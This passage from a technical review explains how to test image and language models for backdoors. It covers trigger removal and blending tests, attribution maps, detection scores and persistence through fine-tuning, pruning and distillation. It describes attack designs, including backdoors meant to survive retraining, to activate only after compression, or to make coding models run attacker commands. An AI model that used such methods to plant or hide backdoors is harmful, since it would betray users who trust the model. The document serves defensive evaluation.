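In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) changed the content of each incoming image while leaving any trigger in place. They blended the image with 100 others and examined the model's predictions for the mixtures. In one example, the model gave a handwritten 8 various labels when it was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the same 8 had the trigger, a small square, in the corner, the model labeled every mixture 7, the target label.

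They measured the effect with entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of one label and highest when it finds all labels equally likely. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i:

entropy of one mixture = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

score of the image = average entropy over its mixtures

A low score suggests that an image contains the trigger. Gao and colleagues set the threshold from ordinary images alone, for example at the value below which 1% of them fall. They then tested 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. At that threshold, they missed no triggered images from CIFAR-10 or a traffic-sign dataset. With one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest score of any ordinary image was 0.029 and the highest score of any triggered image was below 0.00000001. They missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits with the square trigger, although the paper's abstract gives an overall figure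 of less than 1%.

The score is an imperfect test of whether the label depends on the content, because it measures the model's confidence on each mixture separately, not whether the mixtures share a label. A model that confidently gave 100 mixtures ten different labels would also score zero. An evaluator who knows the target label should report the share of mixtures that get it, alongside the share for mixtures made from the same image without the trigger.

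Unlike cutting and pasting, blending works for triggers that cover the whole image. Gao and colleagues tested it with a cartoon cat laid over the entire picture at 70% transparency. The method separated every triggered image from every ordinary one, but narrowly. The highest triggered score was 0.0024 and the lowest ordinary score was 0.0035.

Replacing the content can also show that the label depends on both the trigger and the content. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor meant to work only on images from seven classes of CIFAR-10, the source classes. With the trigger added, 98.20% of images from those classes got the target label, compared with 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concluded that *STRIP* would probably miss such a backdoor unless the defender already had triggered examples. That makes sense, because when *STRIP* blends a ship into a picture of a dog, it weakens the evidence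 for "dog", which this backdoor also depends on. An evaluator can test for this kind of backdoor by replacing the content once with another source class and once with a non-source class. The target label should survive only the first replacement.

### The same tests in text

Kurita and colleagues inserted the trigger "cf" into a negative film review. An evaluator can remove the trigger by deleting "cf", or move it by inserting "cf" into other negative reviews. The evaluator can replace the content by keeping "cf" and changing the words around it, while keeping the review negative. For an inert pattern, the evaluator can replace "cf" with another meaningless string that is about as rare in the training data. If that string also turns the review positive, the model may be reacting to any odd string, and the clean model's response will show whether poisoning is the cause.

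The evaluator needs a list of 20 or so control words, matched to the trigger in frequency and length, because any single word might happen to lean towards a label. The list gives a range to compare the trigger with. If the trigger is a phrase, the controls need to be phrases too, and the evaluator has to delete the whole trigger at once, because a fragment can be enough to activate the backdoor.

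Blending has no exact counterpart in text. In *STRIP*, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead, and expected the trigger to survive most of the time. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on models that generate text rather than classify it. They replaced half of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each prompt, 50 times. Across 12 groups of tests, the chance that a triggered prompt looked more suspicious than an ordinary one ranged from 25% to 55%, which is close to guessing (50%) or worse.

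The design probably explains part of this failure. When half of the tokens change at random, a one-token trigger disappears from about half of the copies, so the test mixes the effect of replacing content with the effect of removing the trigger. An evaluator who knows the trigger can keep it and change only the other tokens.

When the trigger is a common word, the control words need to be equally common. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in a coding model, using "please", "given" or "function" at the start of the prompt as the trigger. "Function" appears in 15% of the ordinary coding instructions used for training, yet the attack success rate was 87% with the trigger and 0% without it. The backdoor therefore probably depends on the word's position as well as the word itself. Moving the word to the middle of the same prompt would test this directly.

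### Why attribution maps are weaker evidence

An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an input that seem to have contributed most to the model's output. A map that highlights the yellow square is some evidence that the square caused the label. Removing the square and checking whether the label changes gives stronger evidence, because the map is only an estimate and can be wrong.

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) measured how often attribution methods misidentify the part of an image that decided its label. They planted backdoors in 36 image models and applied seven attribution methods to images containing the trigger. In one example, a yellow square made the model label a picture of a harvester "tench" (a fish), but the attribution map highlighted some hay. Six of the seven methods failed to mark the whole trigger reliably. The best one, LIME, changes parts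 of the image many times and fits a simple model to the results.

Lin and colleagues scored each map in two ways. For the overlap score, they drew a box around the highlighted region and another around the trigger, then divided the area the boxes shared by the total area they covered. For the recovering rate, they intervened by restoring the original pixels inside the highlighted box, then measured the share of images that got their true label.

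Two models can have nearly the same overlap score but very different rates of recovering the true label. Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.16 on one model with a small trigger and 0.17 on another with a larger one. Restoring the highlighted pixels brought back the true label for 100% of images in the first case and 13% in the second. On the first kind of network, Grad-CAM tended to mark a region that contained the whole trigger and much more, while on the second it tended to mark only a small area inside the trigger. An evaluator could not have determined from the maps alone which region was enough to reverse the label.

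A test that removes a highlighted region may fail even if the region covers almost the whole trigger. Lin and colleagues show a case where restoring nearly all the trigger's pixels to their original values left the target label in place, because the few remaining trigger pixels still activated the backdoor. An evaluator who sees no change could wrongly conclude that the trigger doesn't matter.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the trigger caused the label and judged the maps by whether they highlighted it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses backdoors as the known answer for testing attribution methods. A map that has passed such a test can suggest where to look for an unknown trigger, but using it as independent proof that triggers cause labels would be circular, because the test relies on that assumption.

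Attackers can also manipulate maps. Chou and colleagues found that noise spread over a whole image could produce a Grad-CAM map of their choosing. When the attacker could change just a small patch, only about 10% of attempts both fooled the classifier and hid the patch from the map. Some attribution methods, including LIME, change the input and observe the output, which makes them closer to interventions than methods that use only the model's internal gradients. But they still summarise many small changes in one map, so the evaluator should confirm the result with a single clean test of the trigger.

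### A score that multiplies influence by independence

Wang and colleagues propose UNMASK (distinct from the paper of that title on spurious correlations, cited earlier), a method that combines an intervention with a measure of how well a word fits its surroundings. It works on masked diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once. The method relies on these models' ability to also predict a missing word anywhere in the prompt.

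For each token in the prompt, Wang and colleagues compute its influence and an independence score. They measure influence by blanking out the token and recording how much the model's first predictions for the answer change, averaged over the five answer positions where the change is largest. The independence score compares the probability the model gives the token when the rest of the prompt is visible (c) with the probability it gives the token when the whole prompt is blank (m).

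independence = m ÷ (m + c)

suspicion = influence × independence

If the surrounding words make a token ten times more likely, its independence is 1/11, or about 0.09. If they make it ten times less likely, its independence is 10/11, or about 0.91. The prompt's score is the highest suspicion among its tokens.

Using influence alone flags words that should affect the answer, such as "Peru" in "Name the capital of Peru", while using independence alone flags words that fit badly but may have no effect, such as a misspelling or an unusual surname. The table gives the share of triggered prompts detected using each number in one of the models, LLaDA-8B, when 5% of ordinary prompts raised a false alarm.

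| Backdoor | Influence alone | Independence alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts malicious code | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Bypasses safety training | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Attribute manipulation | 67% | 84% | 99% |
| Content injection | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight rare triggers, average | 46% | 66% | 99% |

The product was never worse than either factor here, but independence alone did as well in three of the five rows, so the evidence for multiplying comes mainly from the other two. Over all 40 backdoored models, the product detected 99.3% of triggered prompts, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods that Wang and colleagues adapted.

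Only the influence score is evidence about what caused the output, since it comes from removing something and observing the result. Independence describes the prompt and helps distinguish an unknown trigger from other influential words, but it also depends on the model used to measure it. When Wang and colleagues took the two probabilities from a clean model instead of the poisoned one, detection of the rare triggers fell from 99% to 46% on average, so poisoning seems to change how the model predicts the trigger.

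Blanking out one token at a time can also underestimate the effect of a longer trigger, because the other tokens stay in place. With "beautiful butterfly gone" as the trigger, detection fell to 61% for content injection but was at least 93% for the other three purposes. An ordinary classifier outputs only labels and can't reconstruct missing words, so an evaluator could apply the influence part to it but would need a separate language model for the independence part.

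### Styles and sentence structures as triggers

Wang and colleagues note that methods inspecting one token at a time miss style and syntax triggers. To remove a trigger such as biblical style, the evaluator has to rewrite the sentence, which changes more than the style.

When the trigger is a writing style, the original sentence is a poor control by itself, because the triggered version differs in style and has also been through a rewriting program. A better set of controls includes a plain paraphrase from the same program, to show the effect of rewriting, and a version in another distinctive style, such as Shakespeare's. The other style serves the same purpose as the inert pattern, because it is about as unusual as the trigger.

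Suppose a poisoned model calls 5% of negative reviews positive when they are unaltered, 9% after a plain paraphrase, 30% in Shakespeare's style and 95% in biblical style. From these invented figures, an evaluator could infer that rewriting adds about 4 percentage points, any archaic style adds another 21, and the biblical style in particular adds another 65. Human readers should check that all the versions are still negative, and the evaluator should also run them through a clean model, since some styles push clean models strongly towards the target label.

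A transfer test is easier. The evaluator applies the trigger style to new sentences with different subjects and true labels, then checks whether the classifier assigns them the target label. If the trigger is a sentence structure, the evaluator can keep the structure and replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives, which changes nearly everything except the trigger.

### Natural images as triggers

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is part of the input's meaning, such as a green car or a car with racing stripes. An evaluator can still test some of these backdoors by changing one feature, such as the car's colour. If the trigger is two objects appearing together, the evaluator needs four versions of the scene: one with both objects, one with each object alone and one with neither. Only the version with both should get the target label.

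Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, where whole photographs of an unrelated subject activate the backdoor. One of their models labels pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". The trigger is the content, so the evaluator can't remove it and keep the rest. The classifier also can't return the true label, because it has no class for fruit.

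ASR here is the share of these unrelated pictures that get the target label, and the clean model is the only comparison for what would happen without the backdoor. Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned models on each dataset. With ordinary training, the poisoned models had an average ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10 and were 94% accurate on ordinary images. The clean models gave the same pictures the target label about as often as chance. That rate was low partly because the team had left out the subject that most strongly activated the target class in a clean model.

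A model can have a high ASR without having learned to recognise fruit. Berta and colleagues also tested pictures of other subjects outside the model's classes. Many poisoned models assigned these to the target class too, almost as if it had become a class for anything unfamiliar. An evaluator should therefore replace the fruit with furniture, insects and other subjects the model wasn't trained on. If the label stays "horse", the effective trigger is unfamiliarity more than fruit.

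Methods that look for a small pattern are poor at detecting such backdoors. Berta and colleagues scored detectors by the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1, so guessing scores 0. K-Arm, which searches for a small trigger, scored 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Comparing a suspect model's outputs on ordinary test images with those of known clean models scored 0.86 on both datasets, with 26 of the 28 models classified correctly. This comparison requires the original training data and method, which few buyers of a model will have.

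### A backdoor that random dropout activates

All the tests so far assume that some property of the input activates the backdoor. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes a backdoor activated by dropout instead. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, normally only during training. The backdoored models keep a little dropout when making predictions, and output the target label when a particular neuron happens to be off. The same photograph can therefore get its true label a thousand times and the target label once.

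Removing, moving or replacing parts of the input doesn't affect this backdoor. Those tests would correctly show no trigger dependence, but that result wouldn't mean the model had no backdoor.

Salem and colleagues ran each image through the model many times and counted a success if the target label appeared at least once, so their published success rates depend on the number of runs. With a dropout rate of 0.1% and one chosen neuron, the chance that the backdoor activates at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table compares this probability with their reported results for CIFAR-10.

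| Runs per image | Reported success rate | Chance of at least one activation | The same, if the test includes the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 46% | 39% | 45% |
| 1,500 | about 80% | 78% | 80% |
| 2,500 | about 92% | 92% | 93% |

The right-hand column assumes that images already in the target class, a tenth of the total, always count as successes. Its values closely match the reported figures, and the paper's definition of success doesn't exclude those images. The reported rates therefore reflect the number of repeated runs, since the backdoor activates in about one run in a thousand.

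Salem and colleagues also measured label consistency, the share of images that keep the same label in every run except when the backdoor activates. Over 5,000 runs, it was 100% for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits but 78% for a set of celebrity photographs. On the photographs, dropout occasionally produced a label that was neither the usual one nor the target.

Before using matched pairs, an evaluator should therefore run some inputs repeatedly without changing them. If the labels vary, a change of label after removing the trigger could be due to chance, so the evaluator has to compare label rates over many runs or fix the model's random seed. For this backdoor, the useful test is to switch off the model's dropout while keeping the input the same, and see whether the occasional target labels stop.

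## Measuring persistence through further training, compression and copying

The tests so far examine a model as it stands, but users often change a model before they rely on it. They train it further on their own data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or use its outputs to train a smaller copy. Any of these changes can weaken a backdoor or leave it intact, and some backdoors start working only after one of them. A claim that a backdoor "persists" therefore means little unless the evaluator names the change and compares measurements from before and after it.

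### The procedure and the retained fraction

The evaluator first adds the trigger to every eligible test input and saves the results, so that every later measurement uses the same triggered test set. This matters because the trigger's position can change the result. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write software, using a text trigger that made them issue a command chosen by the attacker. After further training, one model issued the command in 20% of tests when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. Moving the trigger between measurements would therefore have looked like a change in persistence.

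The evaluator then measures ASR and clean accuracy for the poisoned model and a clean one, applies the same change to both models, and repeats the measurements at several checkpoints. Further training uses the same data, settings and number of steps for both models. Pruning uses the same rule and removes the same share of neurons from each, though the rule will usually pick different neurons in each model. The clean model is necessary because the change itself may alter how any model responds to the trigger.

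The retained fraction compares the gap between the two models after the change with the gap before it:

retained fraction = (poisoned ASR after − clean ASR after) ÷ (poisoned ASR before − clean ASR before)

A value of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means the poisoned model now responds to the trigger no more than the clean model does.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) report all four rates for distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an old one (the teacher). They tested a faint pattern that has almost no effect on clean models, and their own version of an older attack called ADBA. ImageNet-50 is a set of photographs in 50 classes. The retained fractions are calculated from their rates.

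| Trigger and dataset | Clean teacher's ASR (%) | Poisoned teacher's ASR (%) | Clean student's ASR (%) | Poisoned student's ASR (%) | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 99.97 | 3.73 | 97.50 | 0.99 |
| Faint pattern, ImageNet-50 | 5.76 | 99.92 | 2.49 | 81.43 | 0.84 |
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.41 | 97.64 | 95.64 | 91.62 | not meaningful |

The ADBA trigger fools clean models about as often as backdoored ones, so its high ASR after distillation is not evidence that the backdoor persisted. The gap between the two rates was only 3.23 points before distillation and −4.02 points after it. There was hardly any backdoor effect to retain, and the formula gives a retained fraction of −1.24. This fraction is unreliable whenever the initial gap is small, so evaluators should publish the four rates alongside it.

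### Pruning, curves and clean accuracy

Pruning removes neurons or individual weights to make a model smaller. It can break the link between trigger and label if that link depends on neurons the model rarely uses for clean inputs. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested this on poisoned models for faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. In each model, the experimenters removed neurons from one late layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and plotted ASR and clean accuracy as they went.

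The curves had roughly three phases. The first neurons pruned were inactive on all inputs, so neither measure changed. The next ones responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so ASR fell sharply while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning began to remove neurons needed for the ordinary task. The sharp fall in ASR came when between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, depending on the model. An evaluator who measured only once, with half of the neurons removed, would have concluded that pruning doesn't affect these backdoors.

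A report has to give clean accuracy alongside ASR because a badly damaged model will also stop giving the target label. When the experimenters stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. They then tested backdoors that used the same neurons as the ordinary task. For faces, ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. For speech, reducing ASR to 13% meant losing 55% of clean accuracy instead of 4%. Reporting only the final ASR would have made pruning look equally effective against both kinds of backdoor.

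One way to compare backdoors fairly is to fix the accuracy loss in advance. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) did this for spiking networks, stopping when clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. ASR didn't change in three of the combinations tested and fell in the others. The two largest falls, of 25 and 28 points, had standard errors of 14 and 27, so they may only reflect differences between training runs. The paper's explanation is again that the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task.

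Whether a backdoor survives pruning also depends on the type of trigger. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), pruning 60% of the neurons in ImageNet models cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% when the trigger was a picture blended over the whole image, but left it above 95% when the trigger was computed separately for each image.

Quantization, another form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. This shifts all the weights slightly rather than targeting those that carry the backdoor. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, found that a patch trigger's ASR stayed above 99% when they reduced the weights from 32 bits to 8, and above 90% at 4 bits.

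### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training, usually on a smaller dataset and with smaller weight updates. Clean data contain no triggered inputs with their true labels, so fine-tuning on them doesn't directly train the model to ignore the trigger. Any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of other changes to the model. *Fine-Pruning* points out that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't update the weights of a neuron that no training input activates. A backdoor that relies on such neurons could therefore survive extensive fine-tuning on clean data.

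That explanation fits only some of the paper's results. Fine-tuning lowered ASR from 99.1% to 92.1% for traffic signs and from 77.0% to 43.5% for speech, but from 100% to 0% for faces. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of the three models.

Early work on text models showed that a backdoor could survive the user's own training. In a 2020 film review experiment by Kurita and colleagues, the gap between the poisoned and clean models was 95.8 points after the user's fine-tuning. A retained fraction can't be calculated, because the downloaded model didn't classify reviews until the user trained it.

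More recent results vary just as widely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, fine-tuned poisoned ImageNet classifiers on 1% of the training data. These are their results for four ordinary triggers:

| Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.11 | 0.7 | 76.46 | 52.5 |
| Slight warping | 99.98 | 0.0 | 76.19 | 68.1 |
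| Faint reflection | 97.73 | 92.3 | 75.65 | 66.8 |
| Blended picture | 99.89 | 99.9 | 75.98 | 68.4 |

The models with the warping and blended triggers lost about the same amount of clean accuracy, but one backdoor disappeared and the other was unaffected. The result for the patch trigger is harder to interpret because the model lost 24 points of accuracy along with its backdoor.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can depend as much on the training settings as on the backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored language model for 25 passes over clean data, using nine combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). In the six runs with the two lower learning rates, ASR stayed at 99% or 100%. At the highest rate it fell to 33% with no weight decay, 69% with a little and 0% with the most. The rise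 from 33% to 69% suggests that chance differences between runs can be large. Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in all nine runs, so it could not be used to tell whether the backdoor had weakened. A single run with a low learning rate is therefore very weak evidence that a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

The number of training steps also matters. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on clean data for 3,000 steps, and ASR fell unevenly from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and the rates barely moved, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. Nearly all of the loss happened in the first stage, which a single measurement at the end would not have shown. In a separate test with the trigger at the first possible point, one model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that is only six more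 inputs out of 100 and could be chance.

These figures are for backdoors that weren't designed to persist. When Zhan and colleagues designed one to survive fine-tuning, its ASR afterward was 74%, compared with 20% for an ordinary backdoor in the same model. A low retained fraction for one backdoor therefore doesn't guarantee a low fraction for another in the same model.

### When the new task has no target label

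Gu and colleagues met this problem when they retrained their American traffic-sign model on Swedish signs. Without a target label the evaluator can't calculate ASR, but can still measure how much accuracy the trigger costs. For untargeted attacks, *Fine-Pruning* uses this formula:

success rate = 1 − (accuracy with the trigger ÷ accuracy without it)

On American signs, the formula gives 98.5% for the poisoned model and 8.9% for the clean one, a gap of 89.6 points. After retraining on Swedish signs, the rates are 17.8% and 3.4%, a gap of 14.3 points (calculated from the unrounded rates). The retained fraction is about 0.16. Because the two tasks differ, this is only a rough guide to how much of the backdoor survived.

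The evaluator can check whether the trigger still pushes inputs toward the same label by finding the new label that triggered inputs receive most often and comparing its share with the clean model's. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show this. It is best to choose the label on one half of the test set and measure its share on the other half, because doing both on the same inputs makes the share look slightly higher than it is.

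A language model that generates text can still attempt its old task after training on a new one. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers planted backdoors through film reviews, fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, then trained them on programming and mathematics. After this training, an evaluator can measure ordinary attack success rate (ASR) by giving the models the original triggered reviews, even though the programming and mathematics data have no "positive" label.

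### Distillation

In distillation, a student model starts with its own weights and learns from a teacher model's outputs, so a backdoor can reach it only through those outputs. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) explains why many researchers expected distillation to remove backdoors. If the teacher receives only clean images, its outputs never include its response to the trigger, so the student has no examples of that response to copy. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly failed to reach the student, and suggested this was because their triggers rarely occur in the text used for distillation.

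The expectation fails for some backdoors even when the trigger never appears. Wang and Zhao trained teachers in different ways, and three of these teachers had ASRs of almost exactly 100%. Their students had ASRs of 3.64%, 33.52% and 97.43%, so the teacher's ASR didn't predict the student's. Wang and Zhao suppose that some backdoors slightly change the probabilities a teacher gives for ordinary images, and that students learn the backdoor from these changes. That would explain why the students' ASRs differed, but the ASRs alone can't confirm it.

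Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, shows that a student can acquire a backdoor from poisoned distillation data even when its teacher is clean. A student's response to the trigger therefore doesn't prove that it inherited the backdoor from its teacher. To separate the two sources, the evaluator can train another student on the same data without the teacher.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used this control for language models that refuse requests containing a meaningless two-letter string. They put the trigger in 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts and measured selectivity, the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average refusal rate with six similar strings. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, Llama students had a selectivity of 0.910 with a teacher and 0.886 without one, so they had learned nearly all of it from the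 150 prompts. Qwen students scored 0.513 with a teacher and 0.013 without one, so they needed the teacher to learn the behavior.

The same study shows that when a backdoor passes to a student, its ASR can fall and it can also become less precise. With the trigger at random positions, Gemma teachers refused 99.9% of prompts containing it and 14.1% of prompts containing a similar string. For their students, the rates were 79.2% and 25.5%. An evaluator should therefore repeat both the test with the real trigger and the near-miss tests after the change.

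### Backdoors built on patterns in clean data

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested the belief that distillation on clean data removes backdoors. The triggers they designed were patterns found in a few percent of ordinary images. One was the appearance of a small region of the image, and the other was a broad pattern of light and colour across the whole image. They trained teacher models to assign the target label to images containing the pattern, then distilled the teachers using unaltered ImageNet photographs.

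| Trigger | Larger teacher's ASR (%) | Its student's ASR (%) | Smaller teacher's ASR (%) | Its student's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.11 | 0.11 | 99.00 | 0.12 |
| Blended picture | 99.89 | 0.10 | 99.64 | 0.12 |
| Faint reflection | 97.73 | 0.80 | 96.37 | 0.98 |
| Slight warping | 99.98 | 0.09 | 98.25 | 0.58 |
| Natural pattern in one region | 99.95 | 96.23 | 99.93 | 94.83 |
| Natural pattern across the image | 100.00 | 96.65 | 100.00 | 98.96 |

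The four ordinary backdoors disappeared, as expected from the older argument. The two built on natural patterns passed to the students almost intact, with an ASR above 96% in three of the four cases. That argument depends on clean images never activating the backdoor. Some clean images do activate these two, and the teacher's outputs on those images give the student examples of the backdoor rule to copy. Distillation therefore removes a backdoor only if the distillation data never activate it.

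The result depends on how closely the student imitates the teacher. In the smaller pair of models, reducing the weight given to the teacher's answers from 0.7 to 0.5 lowered the student's ASR for the regional pattern from 94.83% to 52.51%, while the ASR for the pattern across the whole image stayed above 93%.

Whether the backdoor survives distillation also depends on the images used. Distilling with a different collection of photographs, COCO, gave an ASR of 100% for both patterns. With 50 ImageNet classes that included the target class, the rates were 94.68% and 99.96%, but with 50 classes that excluded it, both were 0.00%. Lee and colleagues conclude that leaving out the target class took away the examples the students needed. A simpler explanation may be that those students had no output for the target class, so they couldn't have predicted it whatever they had learned. In that case,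 only measuring lost accuracy would show whether the trigger still affected them.

The study doesn't report how often clean models give the target label when these patterns are present, so readers can't calculate a retained fraction from it. This matters because a natural pattern might push any model towards some class. Another experiment makes that an unlikely explanation for the main result. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Lee and colleagues tried three different target labels, and the students' ASR was between 79% and 98% for each. A pattern that pushed clean models towards one particular label couldn't have produced high rates for all three.

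Such backdoors should be easier than most to notice without adding the trigger. Lee and colleagues relabelled 3% to 5% of the training images, choosing ones that already contained the pattern. If a similar share of test images contain it, ASR without adding the trigger could be as high as a few percent, compared with about 0.02% from ordinary mistakes spread evenly over 1,000 classes.

### Backdoors that appear only after the user's changes

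The tests so far measure how much of a working backdoor remains, but some backdoors do nothing in the released model and start working when the user modifies it. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) describes early examples activated by compression. Because the attacker wouldn't know how heavily the user would prune, the paper plots ASR over a range of pruning rates. ASR stayed above 89% throughout the intended range in all but one case, where it was 65%.

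*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2025) studied a standard kind of pruning that removes two of every four neighbouring weights and that common software and graphics chips support. Across ten image classifiers, average ASR was about 4% in the released models and 99.9% after pruning. Average clean accuracy was between 92% and 94% before and after pruning, so the pruned model would have seemed to the user to work as well as before. Fine-tuning the pruned models on clean data left ASR at 99.7% or higher.

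In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues reported a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning activates. They measured ASR on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, before and after a user fine-tuned it on 16 images per class. The attacker had no access to the user's dataset. The table compares this backdoor with an ordinary patch trigger.

| User's dataset | Patch, before (%) | Patch, after (%) | New backdoor, before (%) | New backdoor, after (%) |
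|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.16 | 4.49 | 0.13 | 99.16 |
| Flowers102 | 99.51 | 20.58 | 0.11 | 99.19 |
| Food101 | 99.83 | 40.15 | 0.61 | 99.63 |
| OxfordPets | 99.40 | 56.98 | 0.12 | 99.58 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.92 | 63.58 | 0.24 | 99.67 |

The patch had an ASR above 90% in every released model, and after fine-tuning between 4% and 64% of triggered images still got the target label. The new backdoor was almost undetectable in the released model but worked nearly perfectly after fine-tuning. Its ASR stayed at or above 94% when the experimenters varied the fine-tuning method, optimiser, learning rate and length of training. A retained fraction would not be meaningful here, because the Caltech101 figures would give a value of about 760 if the clean model's rates were zero. The evaluator should instead report the gap before fine-tuning and the gap after it.

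Li and colleagues don't report the clean model's rates, which may not be zero. Wang and Zhao found that a trigger can fool even a clean model. They tested a simplified version of an attack that was supposed to stay inactive in the teacher and activate in the student. The teacher's ASR was 1.51%, while its students had ASRs between 84% and 88%. But adding the same trigger raised a clean teacher's rate of target labels by 89.8 percentage points. The attacker had trained the teacher to ignore a pattern that fools ordinary models, and the students hadn't learned to ignore it. When Wang and Zhao used a trigger that clean models ignore, the students' ASR was about 2%. Fine-tuning a clean copy of CLIP on the same images and testing it with the same trigger would show whether something similar happened in the AAAI study.

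A user who tested only the released model would have been misled, because the fine-tuned model gives the attacker's label almost every time the trigger appears. Guo and colleagues recommend checking for backdoors in the original model and again after pruning and any fine-tuning. The evaluator should test the exact version that will be used, and test it again if someone later retrains or compresses it. A website that distributes models can't anticipate every change its users will make, but it could apply a few common ones, such as standard pruning and a short fine-tuning run on a public dataset, and test each version.

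## Checking whether a backdoor is gone or only dormant after removal

Researchers usually judge a removal method by measuring the original trigger's ASR before and after treatment. If ASR falls from 99% to 1% and clean accuracy holds, they report that the method removed the backdoor. But ASR could fall either because the treatment erased what the model learned about the trigger, or because it broke one link between the trigger and the target label and left the rest in place. In the second case the backdoor is dormant, and a slightly different trigger or a little more training may bring it back.

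Researchers have developed several probes to distinguish the two cases, and nearly all of them share a weakness. Anyone can retrain a clean model until it has a backdoor, and an optimised change to an image can push almost any classifier towards almost any label. A treated model that gives the target label after such a probe may therefore be doing only what a clean model would do. The evaluator has to put a clean model through the same probe and compare:

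excess ASR = treated model's ASR after the probe − clean model's ASR after the same probe

This is the signed form of ASRD, measured after the probe. A value near zero means the treated model behaves on this probe like a model that was never poisoned.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. It measures how much of the backdoor remains inside a treated model by comparing that model with the poisoned model it came from and with a clean model.

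The evaluator first finds the neurons in each layer of the poisoned model whose activity changes most when the trigger is added. The evaluator then runs triggered images through all three models and records the activity of the neurons in those positions. A standard similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, gives each layer a score for how closely the treated model's activity resembles the poisoned model's (S_treated), and another for how closely the clean model's does (S_clean). Identical activity scores 1. The coefficient rescales these scores and averages them over the layers:

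BEC = average over layers of (S_treated − S_clean) ÷ (1 − S_clean)

The poisoned model scores 1 by construction and the clean model scores 0. Suppose a model has two layers, and S_clean is 0.3 in both. If S_treated is 0.9 in the first layer and 0.4 in the second, the layers score 0.86 and 0.14, and the BEC is 0.50. This average does not show that the treatment changed the second layer far more than the first, so the evaluator should publish each layer's score as well.

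Zhu and colleagues applied six removal methods to image models poisoned with seven kinds of trigger. The BEC stayed high in many treated models even when ASR was close to zero. It was lowest for three methods that resemble training against adversarial examples, and notably high for FST, which resets the model's final layer and fine-tunes the model. FST's high BEC makes sense, because if the earlier layers still detect the trigger and only the final layer has lost the connection to the target label, the neurons will behave much as they did before.

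A high BEC still doesn't prove that there is a dormant backdoor. The clean model scores 0 by definition, so the formula can't show how high a model without a backdoor might score. Scoring a second clean model would help, but the treated model could still score higher partly because it is an edited copy of the poisoned one. A neuron in a given position probably does much the same job in both of those models. If the clean model started from different random weights, its neuron in that position may do something else entirely.

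A better control would be a copy of the poisoned model retrained on triggered images with their true labels. If this copy also had a high BEC, the evaluator would know that much of the score comes from starting from the poisoned model's weights.

BEC also measures only how similar the activity is, so it doesn't directly show whether that activity can still produce the target label. Zhu and colleagues compared each treated model's BEC with how easily a modified trigger could bring the target label back. The two were strongly correlated for most of the attacks, but each correlation is based on only six removal methods.

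### Small changes to the original trigger

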